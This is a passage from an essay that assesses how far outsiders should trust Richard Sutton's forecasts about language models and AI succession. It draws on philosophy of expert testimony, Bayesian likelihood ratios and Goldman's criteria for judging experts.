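Sutton's tone toward language models has softened in some respects. He spoke of a "small veneer" in 2025 and of as much as a quarter of intelligence in 2026. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been speaking loosely both times, since he offered no way to measure either amount. By his own definition, a system without goals isn't intelligent at all, so it is unclear how such a system could have a quarter of what intelligence requires.

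His view has changed more clearly on reinforcement learning for language models. In 2025 he was reluctant to accept it as a productive direction. By June 2026 he credited Claude Code with true creativity, and in July, according to 金, he told reporters in Shanghai that the arrival of agents was a turning point that would let the industry return to learning from experience. He could fairly say that the industry has moved toward him, but people who bet on language models could just as fairly say that the move started from language models, which he had advised against.

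He still objects to frozen weights and still thinks human data are running out. Sutton, Javed and Patel all think general intelligence needs continual learning, so the dispute has narrowed to whether developers can add it to systems that began by imitating people, and how well such systems can do in the meantime.

Narrowing a claim is respectable if the narrower claim could still turn out to be false. Sutton's could, although he hasn't specified the results that would persuade him. Some candidates follow from his own premises:

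| Claim | A result against it | A result in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Systems must keep changing their weights to become good at a particular job | Agents with frozen weights match people after a year in the same unfamiliar job | The agents stop improving after a few weeks while the people continue |
| Imitating people is a bad place to start | With equal computing power, pretrained agents keep beating agents that learned from scratch | An agent that learned from scratch overtakes them outside games |
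| Discovery requires a way to evaluate new ideas | Without a checker, purely generative models pick out new hypotheses that experiments confirm as often as those of experts | Models make few discoveries wherever nobody has built a checker |

Sutton's remark that "we just have to see" applies best to the middle row. The claim there has no deadline, so a critic could wait decades and still be unable to say Sutton was wrong. Gowers has been more specific about his own doubts. He will accept that a model has cleared the hurdle he has in mind when it produces a proof as surprising to mathematicians as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of space without any three forming a line.

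### Response to evidence as a sign of bias

An expert's response to new results should be better evidence of bias than the expert's attitude toward AI succession, because biased and unbiased people can have the same attitude. But an expert who barely changes a forecast after a new result isn't necessarily biased. Experts whose theory already allowed for the result have less reason to change their forecasts than those whose theory ruled it out.

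Suppose that at the start of 2026 two experts both put the chance that language models would reach general intelligence at 10%. Both thought that if the models could get there, they had a 60% chance of proving a famous conjecture within the year. One expert considered mathematics a special case, and gave the models a 40% chance of such a proof even if they would never reach general intelligence. The other thought they could only rearrange human text, and gave that a 2% chance. After the proofs of 2026, the first expert's forecast should be

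0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%,

and the second's should be

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 77%.

The first expert was right to change the forecast by only four percentage points, although a critic might suspect stubbornness. The second expert would have trouble justifying the same small change.

Sutton resembles the first expert. He told Patel that mathematics was different eight months before the unit distance result, so he didn't invent the exception to explain that result. But he was answering a question about the Olympiad, where models had already done well, and he may have drawn the distinction because of that success. His record would be clearer if he had given a probability beforehand that a model would produce a major proof.

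Sutton also acknowledges evidence that doesn't favor his own approach. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had shown enough transfer from one situation to another, Sutton replied, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He volunteered that AlphaGo hadn't used temporal-difference learning, the method he is best known for. At MIT, he admitted that he couldn't demonstrate his architecture on a large scale. Someone bent on defending his own approach would probably have left out some of this.

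If the report is accurate, his sweeping statement in Shanghai about all of today's models counts against him. He made it after several prominent results had seemed to contradict it, and days after he announced Oak Lab, which Constantin reported is building an alternative. But the statement doesn't show that accepting succession influenced him, since someone protecting a company or a lifetime's research might have said the same.

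People who expect language models to reach general intelligence should also be able to say how long results like Epoch's would have to continue before they lowered their forecasts. If they answer every failure by predicting that the next model will fix it, no result can count against their view either. Patel did better in his reply. He conceded that Sutton had identified basic gaps in language models, including their wasteful use of data, and said he was agnostic about whether the fixes he suggested would work. He still expected language models to reach AGI first, but he gave no date or probability, so his forecast is as hard to check as Sutton's.

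## How much an outsider should rely on such experts

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether catastrophic forgetting is curable, so they have to take some of what Sutton says about language models on trust. This gives them more reason than a specialist to care about his motives. His motives can affect how far they should trust him, but not whether his arguments are sound.

### When a motive matters

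Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists accept it because of later evidence. Likewise, even if Sutton first disliked language models because they seemed unworthy heirs, their frozen weights would still be a real limitation.

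To argue *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person") is to answer a claim by attacking whoever made it. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the three kinds that logic textbooks usually list. The abusive kind is an attack on the speaker's character or intellect, the *tu quoque* ("you too") is a charge that critics do what they criticize, and the circumstantial kind is an allegation that the speaker's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. "Sutton only says that because he wants machines to take over" is a circumstantial ad hominem. Krabbe and Walton's *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993) discusses a related attack, that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view at all. An example is telling Sutton that nobody who welcomes succession should comment on how close it is.

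It is fair to question a speaker's motives when the speaker asks listeners to take a claim on trust. If the prosecution has paid a witness, jurors have reason to doubt what the witness claims to have seen, but the payment is no reason to doubt a calculation they can check. Sutton makes both kinds of claim. Outsiders can confirm that companies mostly freeze a model's weights before release. But when he told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable", most listeners had to take his word for it, and a motive could make his word less reliable.

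People find it hard to judge an argument separately from the person making it. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant. A reader who has just learned that Sutton once asked whether human extinction would be so bad may find his point about frozen weights less convincing, although that remark doesn't change any facts about the weights.

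### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have studied when learning the cause of a belief should make us doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a case where it should not. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory both explains and justifies the belief. A debunking argument offers an explanation that does not justify the belief, such as "you only think that because your parents did".

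*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose in 1961 to do his graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and was disturbed to think that he might do so because of where he had studied.

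Vavova thinks the answer depends on whether error is merely possible or probable. She imagines an experiment in which people read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterward, they learn that hidden images had primed half of them to misread the data. Each participant now has about an even chance of having been misled, and should become less confident. The experimenter might have been primed too, but has no evidence of it and needn't worry. Vavova argues that people should generally revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

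By this standard, a critic can't argue that language models are obviously going to succeed and that Sutton must therefore be biased. The critic would need other evidence, such as the experiments on wishes and forecasts. In those experiments, wishes had only a small average effect on the probabilities people gave, and it isn't clear in which direction accepting succession would push a forecast about language models. Sutton's position is therefore closer to the experimenter's than to the participants'. His acceptance of succession may be what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a "gray case", in which an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that such cases can still give a person a practical reason to act on the worry. For an outsider, the natural response is to look harder at Sutton's arguments.

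According to Vavova, White thinks disagreement is what justifies worries of this kind. On his view, Cohen should be bothered that able philosophers rejected the distinction, however he came to accept it. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but people who discovered the brainwashing should still worry. She seems right, but someone trying to assess Sutton can observe disagreement much more easily than brainwashing. Capable researchers who have seen the same results disagree about language models, which is a reason to be less sure of Sutton's forecast and equally of his opponents'.

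Both philosophers reject the stricter demand that people give up a belief unless they can independently prove their own reliability. White warns that this demand leads to a very general skepticism. An outsider who ignored all AI experts until they proved they were unbiased would have no experts to listen to.

#### Why the method reaches everyone

Accusing others of bias is tempting because it lets people keep their opinions when others disagree. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines several ways to support such an accusation. One is to reason that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is clever and well informed, the mistake must come from bias. He rejects this reasoning because anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent.

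A better way is to identify something that usually biases people. Suppose a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. We would normally discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that we might not if the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism. The case for discounting Sutton's opinion is weaker on both counts. Researchers have not shown that accepting succession biases technical forecasts the way fatherhood biases judgments of children. Sutton has also volunteered facts that are awkward for his own methods, which suggests that something may be limiting any bias he has.

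People also conclude that their opponent must be biased because they feel sure that they themselves are not. Ballantyne thinks the psychology of the *bias blind spot* should make us distrust this reasoning. People look for bias in others by watching what they do, but look for it in themselves by introspection, which rarely detects it. In one study, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. In another, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who agreed with it did. People sometimes overestimate how biased others will be.

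Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. The pilot knows that a lack of oxygen can ruin her judgment without her noticing, so feeling clear-headed doesn't show that she has enough. She needs an oxygen detector. No comparable instrument exists for opinions about AI, but written forecasts with dates come closest.

People who fear AI need such checks too. They often reply that they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a person can sincerely hope a disaster won't happen and still find it painful to learn that the reasoning behind their fear was bad. That discovery might mean their projects had been less worthwhile than they thought, or their community less effective. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than other people. Employees of language-model companies have a more familiar motive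 to be confident, and outsiders have hopes too. If we discounted everyone who has a motive, we would have no opinions to rely on, so it makes more sense to ask how much a given motive should reduce our trust.

### What a biased assertion is worth

Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.5 that language models will not reach general intelligence. An unbiased expert would assert this with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable the assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false, and here it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After hearing the expert, the outsider should raise the probability to

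0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose that half the time the expert would make the assertion regardless of the evidence, and otherwise judges as an unbiased expert would. The expert then makes the assertion with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the outsider's updated probability that the claim is true falls to 0.6. The table gives the results for other amounts of bias.

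| How often the expert would assert it regardless | Probability of assertion if true | Probability of assertion if false | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25% of the time | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| 50% of the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 80% of the time | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

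The outsider's probability that the expert's assertion is true never drops below 0.5, because this kind of bias can at most make the assertion worthless, not evidence for the opposite. Someone who learns that Sutton welcomes succession and concludes from this that language models will probably succeed has overcorrected.

The percentages can also represent uncertainty about the expert. An outsider who thinks there is a 25% chance that Sutton would call language models inadequate whatever the evidence, and otherwise considers him unbiased, should use the 25% row, which gives 0.68.

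If the bias runs the other way, the expert's assertion is still equally strong evidence. Suppose an expert wants language models to succeed and would keep quiet about any doubts half the time. The probability that they assert failure is then 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is still 4. This matters for Sutton because a wish for early succession would push him toward optimism about language models. Suppose an outsider sees a 25% chance that he would always assert failure, a 25% chance that he would never do so, and a 50% chance that he is unbiased. The probability that he asserts failure is then 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, so his assertion would move an outsider who started at 0.5 to 0.65.

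For the same reason, a concession is equally strong evidence whether or not the expert is biased. If the expert in the 50% row declined to say that language models would fail, the outsider's probability of failure should drop to 0.2, as it would with an unbiased expert. Sutton's praise of Claude Code therefore deserves more attention than another of his criticisms. Hearing an expert repeat a claim adds little evidence, because if a fixed motive led them to make it once, the same motive will lead them to make it again.

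These calculations assume a very good forecaster. A weaker but completely unbiased one might have a 0.6 probability of predicting failure if that prediction is true and 0.4 if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as for the skilled expert who is biased half the time. So an outsider should ask how good Sutton is likely to be at this sort of forecast before spending much effort on his feelings about succession.

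### Goldman's tests, applied to Sutton

Sutton would probably tell outsiders not to defer to him. "There are no authorities in science," he told Cam Linke, the head of Amii, the Alberta AI institute that Sutton advises, in March 2025 (Sutton and Linke (2025), *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke*). 金 reported that in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton told young people to reject ready-made answers and check claims for themselves. He added that this applied even when he was speaking as a so-called authority.

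This is good advice for researchers, who can repeat each other's experiments, but other people mostly can't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle a dispute between experts directly, because training gives the experts a large advantage. The alternative is to judge the experts themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, and their credentials, interests and track records.

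#### Arguments and credentials

Goldman distinguishes *esoteric* statements, which only specialists can check, from *exoteric* ones, which anyone can check. When an argument rests mostly on esoteric statements, a novice may still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished answers are a weaker sign, because coaching can produce them.

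Sutton does fairly well on this test when he talks about learning. Patel pressed him hard, and he gave relevant answers to most of the technical objections, such as his distinction between mathematics and the physical world. He did less well when his answers depended on his own definitions of "goal" and "generalization", and he sometimes changed the subject when the topic was succession. A long debate with someone who builds language models would be a better test, because Patel is an interviewer.

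Goldman assumes that institutions certify people who have mastered what the certifiers consider the basic methods and facts of a field, so credentials are partly a record of agreement with the certifiers. Few people in computing have better credentials than Sutton, but he won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, not for predicting when machines would match people. Hinton and LeCun have also won it, and they disagree sharply about the risk of extinction, so an outsider can't use the award to decide which winner to believe.

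#### Agreement among colleagues and strangers

An expert who agrees with Sutton should count as further support for his claim only if that expert is more likely to agree with him when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is usually right, so are his followers, but their agreement adds no evidence because they would also agree with him when he was wrong.

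In the earlier example, one unbiased expert raises the outsider's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. Agreement from someone who always repeats the first expert's view leaves the probability at 0.8. Agreement from a colleague who repeats that view half the time and otherwise judges independently raises it only to 0.86, so it would take three or four such colleagues to add as much as one independent expert.

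According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can be independent of the first's in two ways. The second expert can use separate evidence, as when two people see the same accident from different windows. Or they can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first missed, and agree only after answering them. Javed, as Sutton's former student and business partner, can hardly offer the first kind. He may offer some of the second, since he narrowed one of Sutton's claims to Sequoia Capital instead of just repeating it. Oak Lab's future employees will add less, because the company intends to hire people who already share its view.

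Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about independence is not true in general. It could fail, for example, when people choose carefully whom to follow. If capable students seek out teachers who are usually right, their choice of Sutton is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they later repeat everything he says. But they chose him for his work on learning, so their choice adds little to the evidence an outsider already has from his Turing Award.

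Sutton's evidence of growing agreement shows why it helps to check who is agreeing. He told reporters in Shanghai that the industry was moving toward a consensus on learning from experience. The two examples in 金's record are LeCun's company and the Openmind Research Institute. Sutton works with Openmind, so its agreement adds almost no evidence. LeCun has a long research career of his own, so his agreement is much stronger evidence. The same is true of Marcus, whose background is in cognitive science, and of the many respondents to the AAAI survey who have never worked with Sutton. But the survey was about scaling up the methods of early 2025, which is a narrower question than whether any system built on a language model can succeed.

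Even experts who don't know each other may be less independent than they seem. Goldman notes that people in the same field often share influences, and many researchers learned reinforcement learning from the textbook that Sutton wrote with Barto. The much larger number of people who build language models have likewise watched the same methods succeed at a few companies, often alongside the same colleagues, so an outsider shouldn't count each of these thousands of confident employees as a separate opinion.

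#### Interests and track record

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. Of the reports paid for by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. Still, a company's favorable report warrants more caution than a nonprofit's.

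Sutton has an interest of this ordinary kind through both Oak Lab and his long commitment to reinforcement learning. These are better reasons for caution than his acceptance of succession, because it is clear which conclusion they would lead him to favor. But Goldman's test is comparative, so if both sides have something to gain, an outsider can use only the difference between their interests. The companies that sell language models have far more money at stake than Sutton does. Goldman also warns that a whole research community can exaggerate its results to attract funding. This is especially hard for outsiders to detect because the experts they would normally consult all share the same interest in funding.

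Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess at first may later be checkable by anyone. For example, only astronomers can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees an expert get many such predictions right has good reason to trust the next one. Correct answers are stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely.

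Sutton has left too few predictions of this kind. He gave a specific date for a Go champion, and it was wrong. His 2001 warning that systems unable to check their own knowledge would remain brittle has held up reasonably well for hand-built databases, though there is no agreed measure of brittleness. His Shanghai prediction about the industry's acceptance of learning from experience cannot be judged until 2034. His forecast that language models won't reach general intelligence has only two possible outcomes, so even if it comes true, it will be weaker evidence of his skill than an accurate date would have been.

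### Learning algorithms, forecasting and ethics

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and when medical studies found otherwise, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks expertise. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of the evidence relevant to a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it.

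Trespassing is less obvious when a question belongs to several fields. Explaining the dinosaurs' extinction, for example, takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and argues that an expert in only one of the fields should usually be less confident about the answer. Sutton's public statements cover at least three areas, and his expertise differs greatly between them.

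He is as qualified as anybody to discuss learning algorithms. An outsider can rely heavily on his claim that current networks forget old skills as they learn new ones, whatever he hopes for. His statements about what large language-model companies might achieve deserve somewhat less weight, because those companies have experience and unpublished results that he lacks.

Whether language models will reach general intelligence by a certain date is a hybridized question. The answer depends on learning algorithms, but also on the price of chips, the patience of investors, government policy and the ingenuity of thousands of engineers. Ballantyne considers three defenses that an expert might offer for answering such a question confidently:

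- The other fields have nothing relevant to contribute. This is hard to believe here, and Sutton himself uses the falling cost of computing in his forecasts.
- The expert's own evidence is conclusive. Sutton didn't go that far at MIT, where he left the question open.
- The expert's skills transfer to the other fields. This is the most promising defense for Sutton.

Skills do sometimes transfer. In an experiment Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot air guns at an underwater target, which appeared in the wrong place because water bends light. Some of the boys had first learned why this happens. When the experimenters moved the target to a different depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it. The principle they had learned applied at both depths. Similarly, Sutton's knowledge should help him understand a new learning algorithm. It is much less clear that this knowledge helps him predict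 what an industry will do over ten years, especially since Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters of human-level AI get almost no useful feedback.

Ballantyne suggests that experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims. Sutton could say that if nobody finds a way for pretrained networks to keep learning, these networks will fail at jobs that take months to master. His expertise supports that claim well, and an outsider could then ask people at several companies how likely that condition is to hold. His unconditional forecast deserves less trust, perhaps about as much as the weaker forecaster in the earlier calculation, whose forecast raised the outsider's probability from 0.5 to 0.6.

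The philosophers Levy and Varley are more tolerant of trespassing. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that people can claim relevant skills and evidence in another field more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they also require trespassers to have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking other people's opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously. Sutton's record on deference is mixed. According to 金, when a reporter in Shanghai asked him whether robots would relieve shortages of teachers and of carers for the elderly, he began by saying that he could give no authoritative answer. But if Byrnes is right, Sutton and Silver overlooked well-known objections when they proposed their way of rewarding agents.

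Sutton's view that people should welcome AI succession is mainly ethical, and his work on algorithms gives it no special authority. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life or a future valuable. A track record can't help either, because no event will settle whether succession is good. Sutton's arguments about pride and entitlement deserve the same hearing as those of any other thoughtful person. The last of his four steps, that the most intelligent things gain power, depends partly on history and politics, so his Turing Award gives him little extra authority on that claim too.

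### Forecasts and policy advice

An outsider can rely on a forecast without sharing the forecaster's values. If a person who hopes for succession and a person who fears it both give a 10% chance that language models will reach general intelligence by 2035, they are making the same prediction. Policy advice is different because it combines a forecast with a judgment about which outcomes are worth having. An adviser's values are part of that judgment, so they can't be removed as if they were an error.

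Suppose a government could protect its citizens from a badly managed takeover by accepting a certain loss of 1 unit, and two advisers agree that the chance of such a takeover without protection is 10%. One adviser welcomes most forms of succession and counts the takeover as a loss of 5 units, while the other counts it as 100. The first adviser's expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so she recommends doing nothing. The second's is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he recommends protection. Neither has made a mistake about the technology, but a minister who heard only "do nothing" from the first adviser might wrongly take it as reassurance about the chance of a takeover.

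The discounting in the earlier table can't solve this problem, because it only corrects for an expert who might make a claim regardless of the evidence. Advice based on accurate evidence can still be wrong for someone with different values. The minister needs the adviser's probability for each outcome, and has to decide separately how bad each would be.

Sutton's advice against centralized control of AI depends partly on facts, such as whether such control would work and whether governments would abuse it. Historians and political scientists know more about those than he does. His advice also depends on how much worse it would be to lose control to AI than to live under a powerful regulator. Someone who thinks that humans have no special claim to the future will worry less about losing control. An outsider who disagrees with that view can accept everything Sutton says about continual learning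 and still reject his advice.

Advice from people who fear succession also mixes forecasts with values. They may recommend slowing AI research because they think disaster is probable or because they place little value on what people would lose by waiting. A patient hoping for a new drug may value that time very differently from a healthy safety researcher. An outsider can reasonably ask advisers who fear succession and those who welcome it what they would recommend if they kept their forecasts but adopted the outsider's values. Advisers who can't answer may not have separated their forecasts from their values.
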